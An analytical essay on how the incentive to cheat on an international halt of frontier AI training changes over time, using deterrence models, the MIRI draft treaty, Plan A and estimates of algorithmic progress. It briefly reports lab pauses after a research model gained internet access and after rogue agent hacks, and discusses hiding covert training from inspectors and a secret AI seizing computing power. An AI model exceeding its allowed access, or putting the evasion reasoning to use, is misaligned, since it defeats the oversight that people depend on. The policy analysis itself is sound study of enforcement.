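# How the incentive to cheat on a global AI halt changes as the halt lengthens

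## What an AI halt would forbid and who might break it

A global halt on frontier AI would be an international agreement that bans training AI systems beyond an agreed size and enforces the ban with inspections and penalties. No such agreement exists, so any account of how one would turn out is a projection. But the idea has moved from essays into draft treaty text, and the drafters expect a halt to last for years and possibly decades. Over that time, someone will be tempted to cheat by secretly doing what the halt forbids, which game theorists call defection. Whether the temptation grows or fades depends on what the halt prohibits and who would want to evade it.

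### Training runs, FLOP and chips

Today's AI models consist of numbers, called weights, that together determine how the model responds. Large models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. A computer sets the weights in a process called training. It feeds text or other data through the model, compares the output with what it should have been, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. The largest runs exceed 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). After training, people can use the model repeatedly, which engineers call inference.

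Developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, so that they can count different kinds of chips together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, says in the *Summary* of its draft agreement that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. A large run needs far more than one H100.

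If we assume for illustration that an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, around 40% of its rated peak, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 3,200 H100s for three months, or one H100 for nearly 800 years. By MIRI's figures, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Proposals for a verified halt rely heavily on the fact that thousands of chips in one building are hard to hide and that the chips come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

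### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the full draft, which MIRI published in November 2025. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. The main limits are these:

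| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Holding more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in registered, monitored facilities |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the compute already used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They deliberately set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Early in a halt, a violator who barely exceeds it would gain little. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 H100s for three months, or roughly $10 million of chips at 2025 prices,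 and with 2025 methods the result would be no better than models anyone can download. A run would have to be much larger to be worth hiding. One of 10^26 FLOP, which might yield something new, takes about 32,000 chips and $1 billion.

The limit on chips is much lower. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own a cluster of that size. On the same illustrative assumptions, such a cluster would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only eighteen days to reach 10^22, where monitoring begins. Five years is a comfortable margin in a short pause but not in a twenty-year halt.

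Developers who want to train in the monitored band would have to give their code, data and FLOP estimate to a new Coalition Technical Body, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve. The same body would monitor the chip factories and track sales. Existing models could keep running.

The draft also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. They include the ban because better methods and data keep lowering the FLOP needed for a given capability, a trend known as algorithmic progress. The ban covers research on more efficient AI chips, ways of spreading training across many sites, and methods that would sharply raise the capability of general-purpose models or cut the cost of training them. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars stays legal. They estimate that only thousands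 or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so enforcers would have fairly few people to watch.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sits above all this and decides by unanimous consent. Penalties start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, members may carry out targeted cyber or military operations against a facility that is developing superintelligence.

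The draft has no end date, only a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues describe a halt of "potentially decades" and suggest conditions for lifting the ban: a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They judge that a five-year pause might not be enough. They also say the halt could fail before the conditions are met. Leaders may come to weigh the danger that a covert project succeeds against the danger of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A covert project is a hidden effort to train AI beyond the limit, whether a state runs it, a state tolerates it, or a private group runs it alone.

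The drafters made a concession by allowing existing chips to be kept under monitoring. They acknowledge the objection that this shortens breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from what the halt permits to a dangerous capability. Scrapping the chips and the factories might stretch that time to a decade or more, but it would also end most of the safe uses of AI that the draft tries to keep.

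### Plan A, a slowdown with growing computing power

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes a verified deal between Washington and Beijing that would slow AI without stopping it. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July, presents the deal as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes an economy that still roughly doubles every year during that period and a mid-2030s America in which 8% of people have paid work.

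Under Plan A, the stock of monitored chips keeps growing while governments hold back algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft holds back both. In the discussion that followed AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader pointed out a drawback of letting chips accumulate, which is that if someone does find a much better method, there will be far more computing power to run it on. Overhang is capability that someone could reach quickly once a halt breaks or ends, because chips or methods have piled up, and Plan A allows a good deal of it. Another participant read the plan as assuming that the treaty will eventually fall apart and aiming to get as much safety research done as possible before then. The project also sketches a harsher "Plan S", which supporters hope would provide more than 25 years, and one of its members wrote in the same discussion that it might even be better than Plan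 A.

### Who would cheat, and for what

Scher and colleagues name two threats to their agreement: covert state-backed projects inside member countries and states that never join. Companies and chip smugglers also belong on the list, because they have different goals than states do and respond to different penalties.

A member state is probably the most capable cheat. It has chips, researchers and security services, and it controls much of what inspectors see on its soil. The American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than any outsider, as a commenter argued in the same discussion of Plan A. Such a state wants a share of the forgone capability (the AI capability the world would have had by that date without the halt) while its rival has none. A government might also cheat out of fear. Scher and colleagues expect Beijing to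 assume that Washington is hiding chips, and Washington to assume the same of Beijing. A covert project can then look like insurance, even to leaders who would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

Under the draft, a member may withdraw openly, but only with twelve months' notice, during which the others can act to take away its means of developing AI further. A member that cheats instead avoids giving them that time. MIRI describes a council that approves short-notice inspections by unanimous consent, so a founding member seems able to block an inspection of itself. The United States and China would address this by continuing to spy on each other, which the agreement would allow.

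States outside the agreement have promised nothing, so they could train in the open and would hide the work only to avoid sanctions or attack. Their incentive is the chance to catch up while the leaders stand still. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They expect nearly all countries to join under pressure from the two powers. The main obstacle for any that refuse would be getting chips, which the coalition would try to deny them through export controls.

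A company might break the halt to make money or to gain a head start for the day the halt ends. The obvious way to profit from a better model is to sell access to it, but a product visibly beyond the permitted level would be evidence against the company. It could use the model quietly for its own business, but that limits the gain. It would also face both its home government's police and foreign inspectors, unless that government decided to ignore the violation, which would in effect make the project the state's.

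Smugglers don't need to be interested in AI. They sell chips outside the monitoring system and profit from the black-market premium, the amount by which the illegal price exceeds the legal one. Even a smuggler who never trains a model adds to the hidden stock, the AI chips that enforcers have neither registered nor monitored, and so makes cheating possible for buyers who couldn't otherwise get chips. Threatening a smuggler's government with sanctions may achieve little if that government doesn't know about the trade.

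### The situation in December 2026

The nearest thing to a halt so far is a series of pauses that companies have imposed on themselves. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller internal research is continuing in the meantime (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). These pauses are short and each company can end its own at any time,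 so they give little idea of how anyone would behave under a ten-year ban.

People inside the AI industry have called for something firmer all year. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, by the count on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They said competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

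An Axios article, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), lists what the executives asked for when they spoke up again on 30 November. Amodei wants a law with audits, powers to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. All of these would permit training that the MIRI draft bans. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but objects that Anthropic itself is still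 racing toward superintelligence. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement.

Governments have moved less. President Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Washington and Beijing set up a formal AI dialogue in September, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. The texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to exchanging views on risks and benefits, but contain no limit on training. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI, by the US treasury secretary's account. Neither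 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

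## How the gain from cheating changes with time

Economists have a standard way to work out when breaking a rule pays. It goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which treats offenders as people who compare what they stand to gain with the chance and severity of punishment. For a halt, the comparison needs four quantities. V is the gain to a cheat whom nobody discovers. C is the cost of the project, which the cheat pays in any case. S is the penalty after discovery, and p is the detection probability over the whole project. If discovery also wipes out the gain, cheating is worth on average

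(1 − p)V − pS − C

A cheat who cares only about the average will stay honest when this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

p ≥ (V − C) / (V + S)

The table shows this calculation for an invented case in which the project costs 1 and the penalty is 90 or 180, in any unit (billions of dollars, for example).

| Gain V | Detection probability needed if S = 90 | Needed if S = 180 |
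|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 20 | 17% | 10% |
| 40 | 30% | 18% |
| 80 | 46% | 30% |
| 900 | 91% | 83% |

With a penalty of 90, enforcers can deter a gain of 10 by catching about one project in ten. If the gain rises to 80, they have to catch nearly half. For a project that lasts five years, that means having about a 12% chance of catching it each year.

### Why heavier punishment stops working

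A heavier penalty can make up for less detection only while the gain from cheating is small relative to the penalty. Economists often draw from Becker the lesson that a heavy fine with few police can deter as well as a light fine with many, which is attractive because a threat costs little and inspectors need salaries. At the top of the table, doubling the penalty halves the detection probability that enforcers need. At the bottom, against a gain of 900, doubling it only lowers that probability from 91% to 83%. Once V far exceeds S, the required probability is close to one, so only near-certain detection deters.

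Penalties are also limited. A company can't lose more than it owns. A state can lose trade and data centres, and under the MIRI draft it could face a military strike, but a strike is also very risky for whoever carries it out, so the cheat may doubt that it would happen. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one participant recalled that people seriously advocated preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but nobody launched it. If a cheat expects the penalty to follow discovery only a third of the time, a penalty of 90 counts as 30, and deterring a gain of 80 takes a detection probability of 72% instead of 46%.

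A penalty has to arrive before the project succeeds, because a government that controls a superintelligence may be impossible to punish. Discovery after the project succeeds therefore shouldn't count towards p.

Finally, V is an average over success and failure. A prize worth 800 with one chance in ten of success counts as 80. So V can grow because the prize gets bigger or because success gets more likely, and a halt could affect the two differently.

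### Forgone capability and what a cheat could build

The simplest argument that V must grow as a halt lengthens is that the forgone capability grows. If AI would have advanced by one step a year, for example, a ten-year halt would forgo ten steps and a twenty-year halt would forgo twenty. This argument assumes that a cheater would gain all of the forgone capability.

But a cheat can't steal a model that was never built, so it gets only what its own chips, staff and methods can produce. It would have far fewer of all three than an industry working in the open. One reader of Plan A calculated that the scenario's Chinese covert project, which begins around 2030, would reach superintelligence in about 2044. In the version where everyone races, somebody reaches it in 2031. The covert project therefore needs about fourteen years to do what the racers would do in one. At that pace, after ten years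 of a halt, the cheat would have made less than one of the ten years of progress that the halt prevented.

A project that cheats gains only a small part of the capability forgone under the halt, though that might still be worth a lot if everyone else has stood still. The gain also grows the longer the project runs. But the effect of a halt's length on the incentive to cheat depends more on whether a project that starts late does better than one that starts early.

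### The overhang debate

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when developers resume after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers who resume jump back up to it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a ten-year pause leaves the world permanently ten years behind. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't claim to know where.

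The difference is large for a cheat. In the earlier example of one step a year, suppose a project works at full speed for three years. (No covert project would manage that, but it simplifies the arithmetic.) If progress resumes at the old rate, the project gains three steps whether it starts in the first year of the halt or the tenth, so the incentive to cheat doesn't grow as the halt lengthens. If progress catches up fully, a project that starts after ten years gains thirteen steps, and cheating becomes steadily more attractive the longer the halt lasts.

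AI Impacts suggests distinguishing the models by asking how much weaker GPT-4, released in 2023, would have been if somebody had done a training run of the same size in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, capability comes mostly from scale, and unused chips can be turned into capability later. If it would have been much weaker, developers learned things in those five years that chips alone couldn't supply. One could similarly ask how much weaker a model trained with 10^28 FLOP now would be than one trained with the same amount of compute a few years later.

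A full catch-up is doubtful. Developers learn by doing, so a 10^28 FLOP training run should go better if the same people did a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also drives further progress, because better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, speed up research and generate data from users. A halt cuts off all of these, so AI Impacts considers catching up even less realistic than it first looks. A covert project is at a further disadvantage because it has no paying customers and can't advertise for staff.

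The argument for some catch-up is that people would keep working during a halt. One participant in the Plan A discussion expected companies to keep making permitted models cheaper and building better tools around them, while researchers prepared in private for the end of the ban. Hardware would also improve. The next big training run could then skip a step and draw on years of unpublished ideas. Strict research bans like those in the MIRI draft aim to prevent this, but they would have to restrain people who have strong reasons to prepare.

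Historical evidence is inconclusive, and AI Impacts doubts that a really good analogue exists. Naval treaties restrained battleship building from 1922 until the system collapsed in 1936. The big navies then built very fast, but they were arming for a world war and would probably have done so even without the earlier limits.

The size of the overhang also depends on how much of the chip industry the halt leaves in place. Another participant objected that the harsher Plan S seemed to let chip factories expand and chip research continue, which would leave the world with far more computing power when the ban ended. A different proposal in the same discussion was to dismantle the entire chip supply chain, and its proponent guessed that rebuilding it and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Such a halt could end with less overhang than it started with.

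A covert project also cannot use most of an overhang in chips, because the chips sit in monitored data centres. To use them for a forbidden run, a state would have to expel the inspectors or fool them. A growing stock of registered chips therefore mainly raises the gain from an open breakout. A secret project can use only hidden chips and whatever methods it knows.

### Is a secret model worth more in a longer halt?

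The same model might be worth more to a cheat in year fifteen of the halt than in year two. By then, rivals who have obeyed the halt will have broken up their research teams and lost some of their skills, so they would take longer to respond and the cheat's lead would last longer. The model would also have more to do, because every year adds diseases that AI might have helped to cure and engineering problems that it might have solved.

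Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that as safety research makes AI less dangerous, the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, keeps accumulating while AI is halted. Eventually these dangers outweigh the danger from AI, and further delay does harm. He thinks that point is decades away rather than centuries. Governments won't all reach this conclusion at the same time, and the first to reach it may see secret training as a public service, and so put a high value on V without being greedy.

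However, the cheater has to hide the model, so it can't sell access or produce a sudden run of unexplained inventions. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses whether AI companies could hide a burst of very rapid progress, and considers it at least plausible that they would want to if the burst took only a few months. It also lists objections, including that developers may need to serve an up-to-date model to many customers to train a powerful one, and that the risk of leaks rises with the size of the breakthrough and the number of people who know. These objections are stronger for a project that has to stay hidden for ten years. They also mean that V and p tend to rise together, because the more valuable the secret is, the more likely someone is to talk.

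States have less of a problem here than companies do, because an intelligence service could use a model for codebreaking or planning without showing it to anyone. It would need few chips beyond those it used in training. A reader of the AI Impacts post estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. On those figures, a project that had finished training could run about 1,250 copies on the same hardware, enough to do a lot of work in secret if the model is capable.

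With a fixed end date, the gain from cheating would shrink as the halt went on. If a halt lasts ten years and a covert project takes four, a project that starts after one year gets a five-year lead, and one that starts after five years gets a one-year lead. After year six, a project is worth starting only to prepare for the reopening. The MIRI draft is open-ended, so a cheat can't calculate its lead this way and may expect two years or thirty.

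Some of these effects raise V over time and others lower it, and nobody has measured any of them. V probably grows slowly or not at all for a company that wants to sell a product. It probably grows faster for a state that wants the model for military use, because the state can use it in secret and its rivals fall further behind what is possible with every year that they comply.

### Would frightened governments cheat?

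All of this assumes the cheater expects to control what it builds. If a superintelligence would destroy its makers along with everyone else, the cheater gains nothing by building one. Participants in the Plan A discussion disagreed sharply about whether this risk would be enough to deter governments from cheating.

The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip supply chain argued that if there were enough political will to do that, neither the US nor the Chinese government would want a covert project, because both would be afraid of AI. The commenter also thought nobody else could plausibly run one with 100,000 hidden chips, put the chance that espionage would expose any attempt above 70%, and expected that bombing would very likely follow.

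Another participant disagreed on game-theoretic grounds, arguing that each of two rivals can gain power over the other by building somewhat stronger AI than would be best for both together. If they think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. When someone answered that countries sometimes keep their word out of honour, the reply was that honour is a separate reason from fear of AI. On this view, the rivals' fear of AI determines what limit they should set, but whether they respect it depends on honour and transparency.

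The sceptic is right about dangers that rise gradually, because a state that goes slightly past the limit gets the whole advantage but shares the extra risk with everybody. Pollution creates the same incentive, and a stricter limit doesn't remove it. The incentive is weaker if the danger rises sharply at a certain level, so that going past it would probably be fatal for the cheat too. Then even a selfish government would stay back, provided it believed such a level existed and knew roughly where it was.

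The gain from cheating depends heavily on how likely the state thinks it is to lose control of the system. As an invented example, suppose a controllable system is worth 80 to the cheating state and an uncontrollable one is worth -300. If the state believes it has a 20% chance of losing control, its average gain is 4, and a detection probability of 3% is enough to deter it (with S = 90 and C = 1 as before). If it believes the chance is 5%, its average gain is 61, and deterring it takes a detection probability of 40%. If it believes the chance is above about 21%, it has no reason to cheat even if it can't be detected.

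Fear of losing control of AI can deter a government from cheating only if that government is frightened enough, and the one most likely to cheat is the one that worries least. Leaders also change over a long halt, so a government's level of fear may change too. The halt is meant to give researchers time to make AI safe, but if they make progress, the chance of losing control falls and the temptation to cheat returns. Enforcement would then have to get stronger. In the example, lowering the chance of losing control from 20% to 5% raises the required detection probability more than tenfold.

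Suspicion of a rival can also weaken fear, since a government that expects the other side to cheat faces the danger whether or not it holds back. One participant considered a case in which both governments knew how to build superintelligence cheaply and in secret. The deal would survive only if each refused to build it, knowing that the other might build it anyway. The participant called this "not impossible" but much harder than agreeing to a verified deal.

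The optimist's estimate of how likely espionage is to detect cheating supports the argument more than the appeal to fear does. If detection is 70% likely, a penalty of 90 deters cheating for any gain up to about 213, even by governments that aren't afraid.

### What cartels suggest about long agreements

The incentive to cheat on a halt resembles the incentive to cheat on a cartel. Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high, and each could make a quick profit by undercutting the rest. When the others notice, they cut their prices too, and everyone's later profits vanish. Each firm therefore compares today's gain from cheating with the future profits it would lose, and the cartel holds despite a large gain today if those future profits are worth enough.

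Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) models a market where demand rises and falls at random. Cheating is most tempting in a boom, because there are more customers to steal but the future profits at risk are the same. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington's *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (1991) instead assumes that demand follows a cycle firms can foresee. At any given level of demand, cheating is then more tempting when demand is falling than when it is rising, because there is less future profit to lose.

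In a halt, part of the penalty S is therefore the future cooperation that a cheat would lose. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to a member state, through safety and shared access to permitted AI, and the state values each year's benefit at 90% of the same benefit a year earlier. If the benefit stays level for ever, its total value from next year on is 90, the figure in the earlier example. The next table keeps the gain at 40 and the project cost at 1, and changes only what the state expects.

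| What the state expects | Value of future cooperation | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit grows by 5% a year | 172 | 18% |
| Benefit stays level | 90 | 30% |
| Benefit shrinks by 5% a year | 59 | 39% |
| Level benefit, but a 10% chance each year that the halt collapses anyway | 43 | 47% |

A halt can therefore survive even as the temptation to cheat grows. If the gain from cheating doubles from 40 to 80 while the value of cooperation doubles from 90 to 180, the required detection probability stays at 30%. The agreement is at risk when the gain from cheating grows and the value of cooperation doesn't, which could easily happen in a full halt if members come to see it as only a burden.

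The last row matters because few people expect an AI agreement to last indefinitely. Alexander points to arms control, where the START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that expects the halt to collapse too has less to lose by cheating and will want a project under way when that happens, so doubt about the halt can help to end it.

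Rotemberg and Saloner also found that a cartel can survive a boom by agreeing on a lower price, which leaves less to gain from undercutting. An AI agreement could similarly reduce the gain from cheating by allowing everyone a little more of what a cheater would want. Plan A does roughly this by having the United States and China raise the limit on capability together, at the same rate, and make the resulting AI available to the whole world.

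The comparison with cartels fails if a state can cheat once and never face retaliation. A firm that undercuts its rivals still has to compete with them the next year, but a state that secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it might have no rivals able to punish it, so the threat of losing their future cooperation would not deter it. Cartel theory is therefore most useful for cheating that brings a limited advantage, such as a better cyberweapon or a head start of a year or two. Enforcers need to find any project that could bring a decisive advantage before it is finished.

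### A hidden project in a full halt and under Plan A

How much a hidden project gains also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. In the covert branch of Plan A, the AI Futures Project assumes a Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research, so the hidden project has about one research chip for every 200 in the open. Alexander assumes a hidden project with a larger share, 1.5% of all chips, and reports that even this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

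Under Plan A, the open companies keep making progress during that decade and reach superintelligence in 2040, four years before the date the reader worked out for the covert project. If the deal holds, the covert project finishes second even if no inspector ever finds it. AI Futures Project also describes dozens of companies around the world catching up with the leaders and all AI research being made public, so a small secret lead would be worth less and wouldn't last long.

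In a full halt, the covert project with the same 500,000 chips would have no legal competitors. It would probably move more slowly than under Plan A, because it couldn't read the latest research from the open companies. But even if it took until 2050, it would still come first as long as nobody else cheated.

A member of the project argued against dismantling the chip supply chain because a covert project with 100,000 chips, which wouldn't gain much under Plan A, might do so under Plan S. In the member's hypothetical, by 2040 the economy has adjusted to life without advanced chips and talks about a safe restart are making no progress. Meanwhile, the covert project has made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research. The member didn't think it was obvious that this would happen, and the project's own models don't settle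 the question.

The other side's good answer was that a lead in software isn't the same as power. In a world with few chips or robots, a secretly built AI would have to start by building factories, which other countries would see and could bomb. Under Plan A, the data centres, robots and drones already exist. A smarter AI could help its owner to seize a few per cent of the computing power and connect it to an economy that is ready to use it. So a cheat is more likely to get ahead in a full halt than under Plan A, where it will probably come second. But a cheat that did get ahead under Plan A would have more to work with and could do a great deal of damage quickly.

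Fast economic growth under Plan A adds another temptation to cheat. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If the two started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. A cheat wouldn't need superintelligence, because a modest advantage kept up for several years might be enough. Plan A tries to guard against this by confining AI-driven growth to zones that all sides monitor.

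AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that the covert project stays hidden and moves fast enough, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. That conclusion also depends on the size of the prize. If detection is 50% likely, the penalty is 90 and the project costs 1, then a project with a 10% chance of success is worth attempting when the prize is above 460. A government that sees superintelligence as the key to permanent security might well value it at more than five times the penalty.

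A reader on AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection, that slowing the United States down could be a goal in itself, so China would win by signing the deal and running a covert project, whatever the project achieved. But China would get that slowdown by signing alone. A covert project would put it at risk, because the United States could go back to racing if it found out.

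## How progress in algorithms makes secret training cheaper

The examples so far kept the cost of a covert project at 1. That cost would probably fall during a halt, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. For a rich state, this hardly changes the calculation. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, enforcers need a detection probability of 9% to deter the project if it costs 1, and 10% if it costs nothing. But a cheaper project also needs fewer chips, so it is easier to hide and more people can afford to try it.

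### The shrinking threshold

Scher and colleagues write that, on past trends, the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. The smallest group of chips that enforcers have to monitor then shrinks at the same rate, if they want to keep the same assurance about what anyone could build. If training a dangerous model takes 900 chips in the first year, it takes 300 in the second and 100 in the third. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor those, and think that doing so would be undesirable anyway.

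The time this takes is easy to work out. If a capability needs F FLOP when the halt begins, the limit is L, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the capability slips under the limit after

log(F / L) / log(r) years

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start of the halt is a hundred times over the draft's ceiling of 10^24. If better algorithms cut the compute it needs by 3x a year, it drops below the ceiling after 4.2 years, and at 6x a year, after 2.6 years. The limit on unregistered chips also weakens as algorithms improve. To keep a 16-chip limit equally strict at 3x a year, enforcers would have to lower it to a single chip after 2.5 years.

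*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) separates two problems. Developers in monitored data centres could reach the dangerous capability without breaking the limit, so the limit would have to come down. Later, small clusters that nobody monitors would become powerful enough too. On the earlier assumptions about the H100, a cluster of sixteen does about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Once methods had improved 500-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 3x a year, a cheat could train the example capability on such a cluster within a year and would no longer need hidden chips.

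The lower the ceiling on training compute, the longer it takes for better algorithms to bring a dangerous capability within it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits, banning training above levels that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, each tenfold cut in the ceiling adds 2.1 years. A capability that needs 10^28 FLOP at the start could be trained within a ceiling of 10^27 after about two years, but it would take more than eight years to fit within the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24. The draft's ceiling looks needlessly strict in the first year because it has to keep working for much longer.

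### How fast the requirement falls

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It uses a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from the effects of bigger models and more data. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7x reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't include progress since 2023.

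*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the institute Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, puts the rate higher, with a central estimate of 6x a year. The researchers combined the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much extra compute improves capability by comparing models within three LLaMA families, since the models in each family differ in size but share the same methods and data. They attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods and data. However, the three families contain only twelve models, and their results differ so much that the range runs from 1x to 50x.

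The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement. His method was simpler. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was about 60x. After considering other work, Scher estimates 20x a year, with 80% confidence that the true figure lies between 2x and 200x.

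One reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result was due to two models whose developers had used compute inefficiently, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher reran the numbers without them. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell only to 44x, so the reader withdrew that objection. The reader still objected that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, and that newer models often do extra computing when they answer a question, which a count of training FLOP misses, but agreed that 3x was too low.

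Scher's figure is less alarming for a halt than it looks because he measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can repeat what somebody has already done. Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability for 3% of the compute. But in a halt nobody has legally built the forbidden model, so a cheat who wants something new has no larger model to distill. It could copy an existing model with little compute, but the MIRI draft already allows those to keep running.

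Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress for all training is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Some evidence supports a lower figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites work on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on science, mathematics and programming tests. Among models with freely available weights, better methods cut that price by a factor of about 3 a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

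The next table shows the formula's results for these rates. The last column shows the results if a research ban cuts the pace to a third, so that a year's improvement takes three years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Years from 16 chips to one | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 10x | 2.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
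| 20x | 1.5 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

At every rate of algorithmic progress above 3x, the original ceiling becomes inadequate within eight years, even with the ban, although the halt is supposed to last for decades.

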